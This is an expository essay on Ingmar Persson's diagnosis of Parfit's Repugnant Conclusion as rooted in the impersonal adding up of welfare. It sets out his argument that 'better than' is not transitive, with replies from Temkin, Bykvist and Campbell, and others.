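# Ingmar Persson on the Root of the Repugnant Conclusion and Its Rebuttal

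## The Repugnant Conclusion and the two main arguments for it

The Repugnant Conclusion is the claim that a large enough population whose members have lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population whose members all have excellent lives. It belongs to population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the claim its name because he found it very hard to accept. He also showed that it follows from premises that most people accept when they consider each one separately, and philosophers have argued since the 1980s about which premise is wrong. Ingmar Persson joined the debate in 2004 with "The Root of the Repugnant Conclusion and its Rebuttal", an essay on the impersonal adding up of welfare. In later work he argued against the transitivity of "better than",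 on which the main arguments for the conclusion depend.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) stated the claim in general terms: however well ten billion or more people might live, we can imagine a far larger population that would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are "barely worth living". Philosophers usually call the smaller population A and the larger one Z. "Better" here is a judgement about how things go, not about anyone's conduct, as when we say it would have been better if the Lisbon earthquake had never happened. "Other things being equal" sets aside complications such as injustice in the larger population, but not the low quality of life in Z, as Parfit (1986) makes clear in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*. That low quality is a bad feature of Z, and the claim is that enough additional worthwhile lives would outweigh it.

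Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person, and zero marks a life neither good nor bad. A life barely worth living is just above zero, so it is slightly good for the person who has it, whereas a miserable life is below zero. The usual example is Parfit's painless, drab life, containing only "muzak and potatoes". In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) also describes lives that are barely worth living because they are so short, and roller-coaster lives whose great goods only just outweigh their great evils. Parfit thought the conclusion less repugnant when the lives are very short, since some of the best things in life would still exist in that version of Z.

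Parfit rejected the objection that we can ignore the comparison between A and Z because nobody will ever have to choose between them. He replied that only the limits on our resources rule the choice out, and that we can imagine a world without those limits. He contrasted Z with Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imagined being who gains so much from every resource that maximising total happiness would require giving it everything. The monster's life would have to be millions of times as good as ours, and we have no idea what that would be like. Z is easier to imagine, because we need only picture one very modest life and then a great many of them.

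### The total principle

The most direct argument for the conclusion uses the total principle, which says that one outcome is better than another if and only if its sum of welfare is greater. Suppose that an excellent life has a welfare of 100 and a life barely worth living has a welfare of 1. Ten billion people at 100 have a total of 1 trillion units of welfare. Two trillion people at 1 have a total of 2 trillion, so on the total principle their existence would be better.

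The argument also works with other figures. If *n* people each have welfare *w*, their total is *nw*. A population at some low level *e* has a greater total once it contains more than *nw*/*e* people, and such a number always exists if *e* is above zero. Parfit compared this to the way the greatest quantity of milk might be in a vast heap of bottles that each hold a single drop.

Philosophers had come close to this result before Parfit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* quotes Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, who observed that on utilitarian principles population should grow to the point where total happiness, rather than average happiness, is greatest. Parfit reached the total principle by considering a woman who will have a child with a permanent handicap if she conceives now, and a healthy child if she waits a few months. Most people think that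 she should wait. Yet waiting would not be better for the child she would otherwise have had, because a different child would exist instead. The total principle easily explains the common judgement, since the healthy child's life contains more welfare. It can do so because it is impersonal, meaning that it ranks outcomes by their total welfare, whether or not anyone is better off in one than in the other.

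Someone who dislikes the conclusion can give up the total principle, as Parfit did. But he then found that he could reach the conclusion, or something close to it, without that principle.

### The mere addition argument

The first of these arguments compares three outcomes. Parfit drew them as blocks, with width for the number of people and height for their quality of life. Figures such as these fit the pattern:

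| Outcome | Who exists | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at 100 | 1,000 billion | 100 |
| A+ | The same 10 billion at 100, and 10 billion more at 40 | 1,400 billion | 70 |
| B | The 20 billion people of A+, all at 75 | 1,500 billion | 75 |

The original people are as well off in A+ as in A. The extra people in A+ have good lives, affect no one else and suffer no social injustice. Parfit called this "mere addition", and to keep the two groups apart he imagined them on opposite sides of the Atlantic before anyone had crossed it. Average well-being is lower in A+ and there is inequality, but it is hard to believe that these are reasons why the people at 40 should never have lived. Many would go further and call A+ better than A, because it contains everything good in A plus ten billion worthwhile lives.

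A+ and B have the same number of people, so ordinary moral principles apply when comparing them. Moving from A+ to B takes 25 units from each person in the better-off group and gives 35 to each person in the equally large worse-off group. B therefore has a greater total, a higher average and no inequality. Parfit argued that anyone who denies that B is better would have to hold that what happens to the best-off people matters most. He called this position the Elitist View and expected few to accept it.

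If A+ is better than A, and B is better than A+, it seems to follow that B is better than A. B has twice as many people as A, all of them worse off than the people in A. The inference relies on "better than" being transitive, which means that, necessarily, whenever X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, X is better than Z. "Taller than" is also transitive, but Parfit notes that "friend of" is not, since Tom may be a friend of Dick, and Dick of Harry, while Tom and Harry are not friends.

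The same reasoning can be repeated from B. Adding 20 billion people at 30 and then levelling everyone to a little above the new average gives C, with 40 billion people at 56.25. If each round doubles the population and cuts welfare by a quarter, sixteen rounds produce a population of about 655 trillion with welfare of about 1. By transitivity, that population is better than A.

One possible objection to the argument is that A+ was supposed to harm nobody, yet by the time we reach B the original ten billion have lost a quarter of their welfare. Parfit answered by moving the case into the past. Suppose that the world was actually like A+ in some distant century and never turned into B. It still seems that the existence of the worse-off group was not bad, and that a change to B would have been an improvement.

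Parfit's own version has a weaker first premise, that A+ is *not worse* than A. From this and the premise that B is better than A+, he inferred only that B is not worse than A. (If B were worse than A, then A+, which is worse than B, would also be worse than A.) Most people also believe that B *is* worse than A, so they hold three beliefs that cannot all be true, a conflict known as the Mere Addition Paradox.

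However, the weaker premise is not enough to reach Z. "Not worse than" would mean "at least as good as" if any two outcomes were either equally good or one better than the other, but Parfit doubted that this is always so. In his example, a novelist and two poets are candidates for a literary prize. We may judge that neither poet is better or worse than the novelist, but that the second poet is slightly better than the first. So "not worse than" is not transitive, and C could be worse than A even though C is not worse than B and B is not worse than A. Arrhenius (2013), in *Repugnant Conclusion*, accordingly lists both transitivity and full comparability among populations as requirements of the derivation.

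A small change in the case removes this loophole. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, starts with a population A of one million people at welfare level 100. In his A+, the same people are at 101, and there are 99 million others at 1. It is much harder to say that A+ is merely not worse than A, because everyone in A gains and everyone added has a life worth living. In Huemer's Z, the same 100 million people are all at 3. Total welfare rises from 100 million in A to 200 million in A+ and 300 million in Z. Z also has a higher average than A+ and is more equal. The principle that such a change is an improvement is called Non-Antiegalitarianism, and Ng (1989), in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?*, had already used it to derive the Repugnant Conclusion. Huemer gets from excellent lives to barely worthwhile ones with just two comparisons and one use of transitivity.

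### The spectrum argument

The other main argument uses a spectrum of outcomes. Everyone within an outcome is equally well off, and each outcome has many more people than the one before, at a slightly lower level of welfare. This argument involves no inequality and no extra group. Parfit called it the Continuum Argument, and Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024) discuss it as the Sequence Argument in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*.

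Suppose that 10 billion people each have a welfare of 100, and that each step doubles the population and cuts each person's welfare by a tenth. The first step gives 20 billion people at 90, and the second gives 40 billion at 81. Each step multiplies total welfare by 2 × 0.9, or 1.8. After ten steps there are about 10 trillion people at 35. After 44 steps each person's welfare drops below 1 for the first time, to 0.97, and the population is about 1.8 × 10²³. Total welfare is then roughly 170 billion times what it was at the start.

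The argument for each step is that the gain in numbers outweighs a small loss in quality. Persson (2014) gives this reason when presenting a spectrum with the same doubling in *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of “Better/Worse than”*. The increase can be larger if doubling seems too little. In *Transitivity, Majority Rule, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Hedden suggests making each population ten times as large as the one before, with 95 per cent of the welfare. At this gentler rate of decline, welfare takes 90 steps to fall from 100 to below 1. If every outcome in the series is better than the one before it, then by transitivity the last is better than the first.

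The fixed proportion matters because a series of ever smaller cuts need not bring welfare close to zero. Welfare could fall from 100 to 75, then to 62.5, then to 56.25, and so on forever without reaching 50. Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, points out that Parfit's statement of the argument overlooks this. Parfit's premise is that for any population there is a much larger one, slightly worse off, that would be better. This guarantees that there is always a next step, but not that welfare will ever get close to zero. Cutting welfare by a tenth each time does guarantee this, but it requires the stronger premise that an increase in numbers makes up for the loss at every one of the 44 steps.

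The two arguments can be combined. Parfit's 2016 paper compares a population at welfare level 100 with one in which the same number of people are at 101 and a million times as many are at 95. The second population seems better. A third, with all these people at 99, seems better still, because its total welfare is greater and more equally distributed. So a far larger population at 99 would be better than the original one at 100. In the simpler argument, we are meant to find this step of the spectrum plausible as it stands. Here it is supported by an argument, and the same reasoning applies at 99, 98 and so on down.

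### What one could reject

Every step in both arguments raises total welfare, so anyone who holds the total principle will accept them all. But someone who cares about equality, or who just compares 10 billion people at welfare level 100 with 20 billion at 90, may accept each step without assuming that principle or adding up welfare. Huemer himself argues from the plausibility of his comparisons towards the total principle. Both arguments do need transitivity, because without it a chain of improvements doesn't establish how the last population compares with the first.

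One could resist the mere addition argument by denying that A+ is better than A, or that B is better than A+. One could resist the spectrum argument by denying that every step is an improvement, either because some step makes things worse or because the outcomes on either side of it are only roughly comparable. Another response is to refuse to rank outcomes as better or worse when they are better or worse for no one. Huemer and Ng accept the conclusion. Persson is inclined to block it by accepting every comparison but denying that "better than" is transitive.

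## Persson's diagnosis: adding up welfare impersonally

Ingmar Persson taught at Lund before taking the chair in practical philosophy at Gothenburg in 2004, the year of the essay, according to an author biography at the bookseller BiggerBooks. His University of Gothenburg staff page, *Ingmar Persson*, lists as his main work *The Retreat of Reason* (2005), a book about which attitudes to time, personal identity and free will are rational. The page includes the essay in a smaller group of writings on reproductive and population ethics.

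Jesper Ryberg and Torbjörn Tännsjö edited the volume in which the essay appeared, *The Repugnant Conclusion: Essays on Population Ethics*. Springer, the publisher, describes the book as the first volume devoted entirely to the problem. Persson's essay is the ninth of thirteen pieces, shortly after two chapters on person-affecting morality, by Melinda Roberts and Nils Holtug, and directly after Stuart Rachels's chapter on the choice between repugnance and intransitivity.

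### The root and the rebuttal

This account of the essay relies on short descriptions by others, not on the essay's own text. One of them gives the root of the conclusion as the impersonal adding up of welfare. The rebuttal comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whose entry Ryberg and Tännsjö wrote with Gustaf Arrhenius. It cites Persson's essay, together with Rachels's chapter and a 1987 article by Larry Temkin, for the view that denying the transitivity of "better than" blocks the reasoning behind the conclusion. Neither description gives the steps of Persson's argument. The following reconstruction is therefore an inference from the diagnosis and from the way Parfit arrived at the total principle:

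1. Every life with welfare above zero adds something to the value of an outcome.
2. How much it adds depends only on how much welfare it contains, and not on whose life it is or whether that person would have existed anyway.
3. The value of an outcome is the sum of what all the lives in it add.
4. So a large enough number of lives barely worth living has more value than any given number of excellent lives.

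On an impersonal view, it doesn't matter whose life it is. Parfit needed something like this to explain why the woman in his example should wait to conceive. If we also add up welfare, enough additional lives can make up for any loss of quality.

Neither adding up welfare nor treating it impersonally is enough on its own to rank Z above A. Ranking outcomes by their average welfare is just as impersonal, but it puts A above Z. A rule that sums gains and losses only for people who exist in both outcomes does add, but it gives no weight to the extra people in Z. Bader's *Person-affecting utilitarianism* makes the related point that calling the value of a distribution a sum leaves open what we are summing, which could be the goodness of people's well-being for them or its impersonal goodness.

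Persson's diagnosis does not fully explain the Repugnant Conclusion, because the mere addition and spectrum arguments do not depend on summing welfare. That would be a good reason for a rebuttal to challenge transitivity, though we can only guess whether it was Persson's reason in 2004.

### Impersonal and person-affecting value

If impersonality is part of the problem, an obvious remedy is a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. Whether this helps depends on whether existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. Arrhenius (2015) calls this the existential question in *The Affirmative Answer to the Existential Question and the Person Affecting Restriction*.

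Parfit and John Broome have both been inclined to deny that living can be better for someone than never living. Broome argues that if living were better for a woman than never living, never living would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, there would have been no one for it to be worse for.

This answer removes the Repugnant Conclusion. Let A contain 10 billion people at welfare level 100, and let Z contain 2 trillion different people at level 1. Nobody exists in both, so nobody is better off in one than in the other, and neither population can be better. But most people who find the conclusion repugnant believe that A *is* better. The view implies this only when the people in A also exist in Z, because then each of them is 99 units worse off in Z and the extra people don't count.

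It also has worse consequences. Arrhenius describes a choice between two futures that are equally good for everyone now alive. In one, all future people have excellent lives. In the other, the same number of different people have hellish lives. If existence is never better or worse for anyone, the excellent future is not better for its people and the hellish one is not worse for its people, so a person-affecting view cannot rank the first above the second. Arrhenius concludes that anyone who answers no to the existential question has to give up the person-affecting view, which seems right. By the same reasoning, we would also have to give up the judgement that the woman in Parfit's example should wait.

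Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz defend the opposite answer, as do Holtug, Roberts and Matthew Adler. "Better for" is a relation between a person and two states of affairs, and it holds only if the person exists. A woman's life can therefore be better for her than never existing, since she exists. They can say this without saying that she would have been worse off had she never existed, because the relation would then have lacked one of its terms. On this view the excellent future is better than the hellish one for the people who would live in it.

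But the Repugnant Conclusion returns if we treat never existing as equivalent to a welfare of zero, so that a life at level 1 benefits the person who has it by 1. If the 10 billion people in A are also among the 2 trillion in Z, they lose 990 billion units in total when we move from A to Z. The other 1,990 billion people gain 1 unit each. The net benefit is 1,000 billion, which is the difference between the total welfare in Z and in A. Adding up benefits to persons therefore gives the same ranking as adding up welfare impersonally.

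Arrhenius shows that the result doesn't depend on adding up welfare. Huemer's version of the mere addition argument illustrates the derivation. In his A+, the million people in A are slightly better off, and 99 million others have lives barely worth living. If existence can benefit people, A+ is better for everyone who would exist in either outcome, so it is hard to deny that A+ is better than A. Arrhenius adds a weak condition called inequality aversion. It requires only that, for any high, middle and low level of welfare, equality at the middle level is at least as good as a split between the high and low levels when enough people are at the low level. If 99 million is enough, a population of 100 million at welfare level 3 is at least as good as A+ and therefore, by transitivity, better than A.

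A defender of the person-affecting view could reject inequality aversion, perhaps by giving absolute priority to the welfare of the best-off. Arrhenius replies that a defender of impersonal value could do the same. If rejecting inequality aversion is what blocks the argument, the person-affecting view plays no part in blocking it.

A further proof works on either answer to the existential question. Suppose that a million people at 100 are at least as good as any number of people at 3 or below. Then they are at least as good as 100 million people at 3, and so better than the same 100 million at 2. Suppose also that the 100 million at 2 are at least as good as a mixed population of the original million at 101 and 99 million others at 1. By transitivity, the original million at 100 are better than the mixed population. Yet the mixed population is better for the million and worse for nobody,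 so on a person-affecting view it cannot be worse.

Jeff McMahan takes a position between the two answers. As Johansson (2012) summarises it in *The Benefits and Harms of Existence and Non-existence*, a person with a life worth living receives a *noncomparative* benefit by coming into existence. Her life is good for her, although it cannot be better for her than never existing. McMahan holds that this gives us a moral reason to create her. He also acknowledges that his position leads to the Repugnant Conclusion and can make creating someone better than saving people's lives. So Broome's answer to the existential question is not enough to avoid the conclusion. One also has to deny that the goodness of a possible life counts in favour of creating it.

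Even that may not preserve the attractions of person-affecting views. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley considers views on which the moral importance of a person's welfare depends on when, or in which possible outcomes, that person exists. Thornley uses cases in which one person divides into two to argue that these views either face versions of the problems facing impersonal views or are not very person-affecting.

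### Persson on merely possible persons

In *Inclusive Ethics* (2017), Persson goes further than Arrhenius and Rabinowicz by claiming that never existing is worse than existing with a good life for merely possible persons, those who could have existed but never do. In a review of the book, Kaspar describes a moral theory built on beneficence and an extreme egalitarian form of justice, both of which extend to merely possible conscious beings. One result is that preventing possible fetuses from existing harms them. Kaspar finds this claim hard to assess because it is so far from current thinking.

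In *Persson's Merely Possible Persons* (2020), Bykvist and Campbell reproduce the central argument, which has two premises that Persson regards as incontestable. The first is that nothing is intrinsically good or bad for a being who has never existed. The second is that it is worse for a being if nothing is intrinsically good or bad for it than if things are, on the whole, intrinsically good for it. Persson infers that never having existed is worse for possible beings than an existence that is good overall.

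He supports this with an analogy to an anencephalic infant, who lacks most of its brain and never becomes conscious, so nothing in its life is intrinsically good or bad for it. Persson thinks it indisputable that such a life is worse for the infant than a conscious life that is mostly good. Nothing is intrinsically good or bad for a being that never exists either, so never existing should also be worse for it than a good life.

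Persson also explains why he thinks noncomparative benefits are not enough. Suppose that you can either create A, who would have a good life, or do something for B, who will exist whatever you do. If you help B instead of creating A, and the uncreated A does not count morally, you have done the best you could for everyone who counts. The supposed reason to create A disappears once you fail to act on it. Persson therefore holds that there is a real reason to create A only if A can lose out by not existing.

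Bykvist and Campbell find faults in the wording of the main argument and repair them. In their version, non-existence is neither good nor bad overall for a merely possible being, and any state that is neither good nor bad for a being is worse for it than a state that is good for it. Persson told them he would accept this version if it were stated in terms of intrinsic value and of what *would* be good or bad for a being.

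Bykvist and Campbell's main objection is to the step from "neither good nor bad" to "neutral". Something at zero degrees has a temperature, so we can compare it with warmer things. A number has no temperature, so it is neither colder nor warmer than anything. Persson needs never existing to have a neutral value, just as something at zero degrees has a temperature, but his premise establishes only that it is neither good nor bad, which is also true of things that have no value for a being. This objection seems weightier than their complaints about wording, because without a neutral value there is nothing to compare with a good life. Persson could say that value comparisons work differently from comparisons of temperature or height, but Bykvist and Campbell find no argument for that in the book.

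They also doubt that there are any merely possible beings. Persson infers that there are from the possibility that some beings will begin to exist in the future. It is possible that the pope will have two children, but it doesn't seem to follow that there are, in any sense, two possible children of the pope. The inference would be justified by the Barcan formula, a controversial principle of modal logic on which, if there could be something of a certain kind, then there is something that could be of that kind. Persson told them that he did not mean to rely on the formula.

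A third difficulty concerns a child Bykvist and Campbell call Tommy, who has a painful condition and an utterly miserable life. On Persson's view it would have been better for Tommy never to exist, since things would then have been neutral for a merely possible being. If that being is Tommy, then something with no location and no causal powers could have been a flesh-and-blood child, yet being concrete seems essential to a child. If it is not Tommy, its situation doesn't show what would have been better for him. In conversation Persson seemed to accept that the two are distinct, and compared merely possible beings to properties that concrete beings "actualize". Bykvist and Campbell answer that this still doesn't address what would have been better for Tommy, and that things can hardly be neutral for something like a property.

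In their view, the example of the anencephalic infant does not help, because the infant is at least a living animal. They also don't think that a reason to create someone has to disappear when we ignore it. The reason can be that an action *would* result in someone having a good life, which is true whether or not anyone performs the action.

The University of Gothenburg lists a 2021 reply by Persson in the journal *Utilitas* and a 2024 article, "Compassion for Possible Beings". The article's title suggests that he has not abandoned the position.

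### Impersonality or addition

If Persson is right about merely possible persons, he cannot escape the Repugnant Conclusion by moving to a person-affecting view. Choosing A over Z would be worse for an enormous number of people who would never exist, each of whom would miss a life slightly worth living. If Bykvist and Campbell are right, it would not be worse for them. But Bykvist and Campbell still allow that we can have a reason to create someone because her life would be good for her, and McMahan's case shows how such a reason can lead back to the Repugnant Conclusion. They agree with Persson that additional good lives can matter, but disagree about why.

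This is only indirect evidence about the 2004 diagnosis, since *Inclusive Ethics* came thirteen years later and the descriptions of the essay don't mention merely possible persons. But if Persson's views didn't change in between, the fault he found must lie mainly in adding up welfare, and much less in doing so impersonally. The encyclopedia's placing of the essay fits this reading, since it cites Persson for rejecting transitivity and does not include him among those who propose a person-affecting solution. The 2014 article also fits, since Persson asks there whether the difference in value between two distant outcomes in a spectrum has to be the sum of the smaller differences between them. But that article does not cite the 2004 essay, so it cannot settle what he argued in 2004.

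This reading would also connect the root with the rebuttal. If the value of every outcome is a sum, then "better than" means "has a greater sum than", which is a transitive relation, so anyone who denies transitivity must deny that the value of every outcome is a sum. Both of Arrhenius's derivations also use transitivity, so Persson could agree that existence benefits people and accept every comparison in those derivations without having to conclude that Z is better than A.

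## Persson's argument that "better than" is not transitive

In 2014, ten years after his essay on the root of the Repugnant Conclusion, Persson wrote that he was inclined to block the conclusion by denying that "better than" is transitive. He had already argued, in *Why There Cannot Be Transitivity With Respect to Supervenient Properties* (2006), that two things can each exactly resemble a third in some respect without exactly resembling each other. The 2014 article applies this idea to "better than". *Inclusive Ethics* also has a chapter on the Repugnant Conclusion and the nontransitivity of value relations. We cannot assume that Persson already had this argument in 2004.

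### Two views of the goodness of outcomes

Persson's article responds to the philosopher Larry Temkin. In *Rethinking the Good* (2014), a summary of his 2012 book of the same name, Temkin distinguishes two ways of thinking about how good an outcome is. On the Internal Aspects View, an outcome's goodness depends only on its own features. Temkin thinks it natural to add that a number, or a range of numbers, could in principle represent that goodness. Transitivity then follows, because if A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, A's must be higher than C's.

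On the Essentially Comparative View, the factors relevant to an outcome's goodness, or their importance, can change with what we compare it to. So A might be better than B, and B better than C, each on the factors that matter for that pair, while A is not better than C.

Persson accepts that this can happen in the mere addition argument. Suppose that inequality is not bad when it results from creating people with good lives. Then it does not count against A+ when we compare A+ with A. But it does count against A+ when we compare A+ with B, since the same people exist in both and are equally well off in B. So A+ may be better than A, and B better than A+, without B being better than A.

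Temkin explains the spectrum argument in a similar way. When we compare neighbouring outcomes, we let a gain in numbers make up for a loss in quality, but we refuse to when we compare the two ends. Persson finds this unsatisfactory. He imagines that all the welfare in the spectrum comes from one sort of physical pleasure, such as the taste of food, which varies only in intensity and duration. The same two factors then matter in every comparison. The gap between distant outcomes also consists of the gaps between neighbours, so it is hard to see how its value could be anything but their sum. Temkin can explain why equality matters to one comparison and not to another in mere addition, but Persson objects that in the spectrum Temkin simply postulates a shift in which factors matter because transitivity seems to fail.

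Persson's alternative is to keep the Internal Aspects View, at least for simple cases, and to give up the numbers.

### Why sameness might not be transitive

The argument depends on supervenience, a relation between a thing's properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it as "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". For instance, if value supervenes on other properties, two outcomes cannot differ in value unless they also differ in those properties.

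Persson uses the word more narrowly, requiring that a supervenient property also be distinct from the properties it depends on, so that they neither entail it nor are identical to it. Being coloured does not supervene on being yellow, because anything yellow is already coloured. The weight of a table does not supervene on the weights of its parts either, since we can calculate the table's weight from theirs. Persson's main examples of supervenient properties are value, colour, taste and the painfulness of a physical stimulation such as a cut or a burn. He assumes without argument that these are distinct from their bases. If goodness is identical to some natural property, as some philosophers hold, his argument does not apply to it.

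Supervenience works in only one direction. A difference in pain requires a difference in what causes it, but a difference in the cause need not produce a difference in pain. Persson builds on this in four steps, which he labels as follows:

1. *Simp*: X and Y may be exactly alike in a supervenient property, and so may Y and Z, even though the underlying properties differ within each pair.
2. *Add*: Although neither of those underlying differences is large enough to produce a difference in the supervenient property, the underlying difference between X and Z may be large enough.
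3. *Trans*: If Add is true, then exact sameness in a supervenient property is not transitive.
4. *Conclusion*: Exact sameness in a supervenient property is not transitive.

Let X, Y and Z be stimulations of one, two and three units, respectively. Suppose the person can feel a difference in pain only when two stimulations differ by at least two units. Then X and Y hurt equally, and so do Y and Z, but Z hurts more than X.

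Persson needs only the possibility of such a case, and does not claim that X and Z always fail to match. If sameness is transitive, X and Z *must* match whenever both match Y, so one possible exception refutes its transitivity. One could object that identity is transitive by its nature, so X and Z cannot differ. Persson replies that this argues in the wrong direction, from the supervenient property to its base. Because the stimulations determine the pains, we should first ask what the difference between one unit and three could produce, and then see whether transitivity holds.

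### From equal pain to "better than"

The next step is to add duration. Persson gives no figures for this, but the following ones fit his description:

| | Stimulation | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 unit | 10 minutes |
| Y | 2 units | 9 minutes |
| Z | 3 units | 8 minutes |

Y feels no worse than X and ends a minute sooner, so Y is better than X. For the same reason, Z is better than Y. But Z feels worse than X, and this may matter more than the two minutes saved. In that case, Z is not better than X, and "better than" is not transitive.

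In a spectrum, neighbouring outcomes differ in quality as well as in quantity, so Persson gives another example in which each pain is slightly milder than the one before but lasts much longer. Suppose that every two full units of stimulation make one noticeable step in pain, and that X, Y and Z now have nine, six and three units. X is one step more painful than Y, and Y is one step more painful than Z, with a unit left over each time that makes no difference to how they feel. But X is three steps more painful than Z, because they differ by six units. Suppose also that Y lasts twice as long as X, Z lasts twice as long as Y, and each doubling is as bad as one and a quarter steps. Then Y is worse than X and Z is worse than Y, yet Z is better than X, because Z is three steps milder and its two doublings are only as bad as two and a half steps.

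No one could use these steps to assign each stimulation a level of painfulness, because if X were one step above Y on some scale, and Y one step above Z, X would be only two steps above Z. Persson therefore thinks we have to give up numerical models of value. He locates the imprecision in how intensity depends on stimulation, and it would let a large difference in value exceed the sum of the small differences it contains.

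The argument lets us accept that each population in the Repugnant Conclusion's spectrum is better than the one before. The loss of quality between the first and last populations may be greater than the sum of the small losses along the way, and no gain in numbers need outweigh it. Persson offers this explanation for some simple spectrum cases, but allows that cases involving more complex value judgements may need Temkin's comparative explanation.

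He also answers John Broome, who holds that comparatives such as "better than" are transitive as a matter of meaning. Persson's counterexample uses three objects, each partly yellow and partly green. Y's green is greener than X's, but its yellow is paler. Z matches X in both colours, so its yellow is yellower than Y's. Y is then "yellower or greener" than X, and Z is yellower or greener than Y, but Z is not yellower or greener than X. The counterexample is weak because X is also yellower than Y. X and Y are therefore each yellower or greener than the other, whereas two outcomes cannot each be better than the other.

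### Relative, unfelt and rough differences

The more serious objections concern the claim that Y matches both X and Z. According to one, which Persson calls Rel, how painful Y is depends on what we compare it with. Y would be painful to one degree when compared with X and to another when compared with Z. Transitivity would then not fail, because it applies only if Y stays the same in both comparisons.

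Persson replies that Y can stay the same. One kind of pain may result from one or two units of stimulation, and another from two or three. Y, at two units, falls in both ranges, so it can share one kind of pain with X and another with Z, even though X and Z do not match. Persson admits that he cannot rule out the relative description and claims only that his own is also possible.

Another objection, Par, draws a parallel with length. If two rods differ in length but each seems the same length as a third, at least one of them must differ from the third by an amount too small for our instruments to detect. Perhaps the same is true of pains. Parfit believed that someone's pain could become less bad by an amount too small for that person to notice, because the person could mind it slightly less without being aware of this.

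Persson thinks that length is a poor model for pain. Only a difference in length can explain why one rod is longer than another, so we have to suppose that there was a difference we didn't detect. But the two extra units of stimulation already explain a difference in pain between X and Z. He also imagines someone who feels a pinprick in each hand at the same moment, detects no difference even when paying careful attention, and shows no preference for avoiding one over the other. There seems to be no reason to say that one pain is worse. If pain exists only in being felt, there can't be a difference in pain that nobody feels.

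According to the third objection, Rough, the matches are real but imprecise. We might call Joyce, Kafka and Proust equally great because their novels are too different for a finer judgement. In a long series of such writers, we could find no difference in greatness between neighbours but still find one between the first and the last. Persson agrees that roughness can explain such cases, but thinks that comparing two simple pains can be as precise as any comparison of value. Someone with more sensitive nerves might feel a difference between X and Y, but this would show only that they feel two kinds of pain where we feel one.

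A critic could also define exact sameness so that Y and Z match only if they compare the same way with everything else, including X. Persson calls this question-begging. Whether two pains match should depend only on those two pains, but this definition makes it depend on a third.

Persson distinguishes his argument from a sorites, the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain at a time never seems to turn a heap into something else. A heap consists of its grains, so each removal leaves slightly less of a heap, whether or not anyone notices. Pain, however, does not consist of the physical stimulation that causes it, and if it is distinct from that cause, it can stay exactly the same when the stimulation changes slightly. When it does, there is no small difference in pain for us to overlook.

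### Temkin's reply

In *Reply to Persson*, Temkin (2014) would welcome Persson's argument if it worked, since it would add to his own case against transitivity. He accepts Simp, because different bases can produce the same value, but rejects Add, at least on the Internal Aspects View.

Suppose X has value K and Z has a different value, M. On the Internal Aspects View, Y's value depends only on Y, so it cannot be both K and M. Y therefore cannot match both X and Z in value. K and M are names for values, not numbers, so giving up numerical models does not avoid the problem.

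Perhaps Y has a third value, L, so close to K and M that we cannot tell it from either. Temkin compares this to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of the same length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. When we consider X, Y and Z together and see that K and M differ, we can infer that L is not identical to both, even if it seemed to be when we compared the outcomes in pairs. Persson had already discussed feeling three pains at once, and he expects that divided attention would make a small difference between X and Z harder to notice, so all three would seem the same. This is plausible psychology, but Temkin's point depends only on the verdicts Persson gives, not on anyone feeling three pains at once.

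Temkin also considers outcomes whose values have several parts. X and Y might share one part, and Y and Z another, while X and Z share none. Someone might judge X and Y equally good by considering only the part they share. Temkin replies that this would be a mistake, because X and Y also differ. If there were some reason to ignore the parts that differ, and which parts we ignored depended on the comparison, we would be relying on the Essentially Comparative View again.

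This seems to me the right answer to Persson's two kinds of pain as well.

If one kind of pain comes from one or two units and another from two or three, Y has both kinds, while X has only one. X and Y therefore share a kind of pain but are not exactly alike. Sharing *some* kind of pain is unsurprisingly not transitive, just as having a friend in common is not.

Persson could say instead that the two kinds describe only what causes the pain, not anything in the pain itself. Whether two pains match would then be a basic fact about the pair. This avoids giving Y two values, but it weakens the inference that Y is better than X. Y was better because it was shorter and *exactly* as painful. If matching means only that neither pain is worse, a slightly shorter duration may not be enough to make Y better, just as a slight improvement in a poet who is roughly comparable to a novelist need not make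 the poet better than the novelist. Persson therefore needs the pains to be exactly the same in painfulness, which Temkin's argument rules out.

Temkin also objects that the argument fits the spectrum poorly. In the spectrum, people can clearly perceive the difference in quality at each step, and they have a definite preference between neighbours. Persson's longer example does allow for perceptible steps, but the unfelt part of each step is always smaller than one noticeable difference. If the perceptible losses are large, the unfelt parts add little to them. The unfelt parts matter most when each step is too small to feel, and such a series looks much more like a sorites than the spectrum that Temkin and Parfit discuss.

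Finally, Temkin asks what would replace numerical models. He agrees that they have problems, but finds that Persson's article does not give even a broad sketch of another way to understand internal value.

### Cycles from internal features alone

Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, calls Temkin's reply to Persson persuasive but argues, on different grounds from Persson's, that the Internal Aspects View still does not guarantee transitivity. The view requires that better outcomes have higher values and that an outcome's value stays the same whatever we compare it with. Transitivity follows only if we add that values can be ranked like numbers on a line, and a value might instead have several dimensions.

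Suppose that three people will all get the same fruit, and that these figures show how good each outcome is for each of them:

| | Good for Alan | Good for Betty | Good for Chico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples for all | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Bananas for all | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Cherries for all | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Adding up the figures puts apples first with 11, then bananas with 7 and cherries with 3. But suppose one outcome is better than another if it is better for most people. Then apples beat bananas because Alan and Chico do better, bananas beat cherries because Alan and Betty do better, and cherries beat apples because Betty and Chico do better. This is Condorcet's paradox, a familiar result about voting, with dimensions of value in place of voters. The figures never change, and each person counts equally in every comparison.

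Majority rule is not a plausible theory of value, as Muñoz admits, because it ignores how *much* better one outcome is than another. Cherries would beat apples even if apples were a million times as good for Alan. But the example shows that fixed, internal values can produce a cycle without unfelt differences or doubtful claims of exact sameness.

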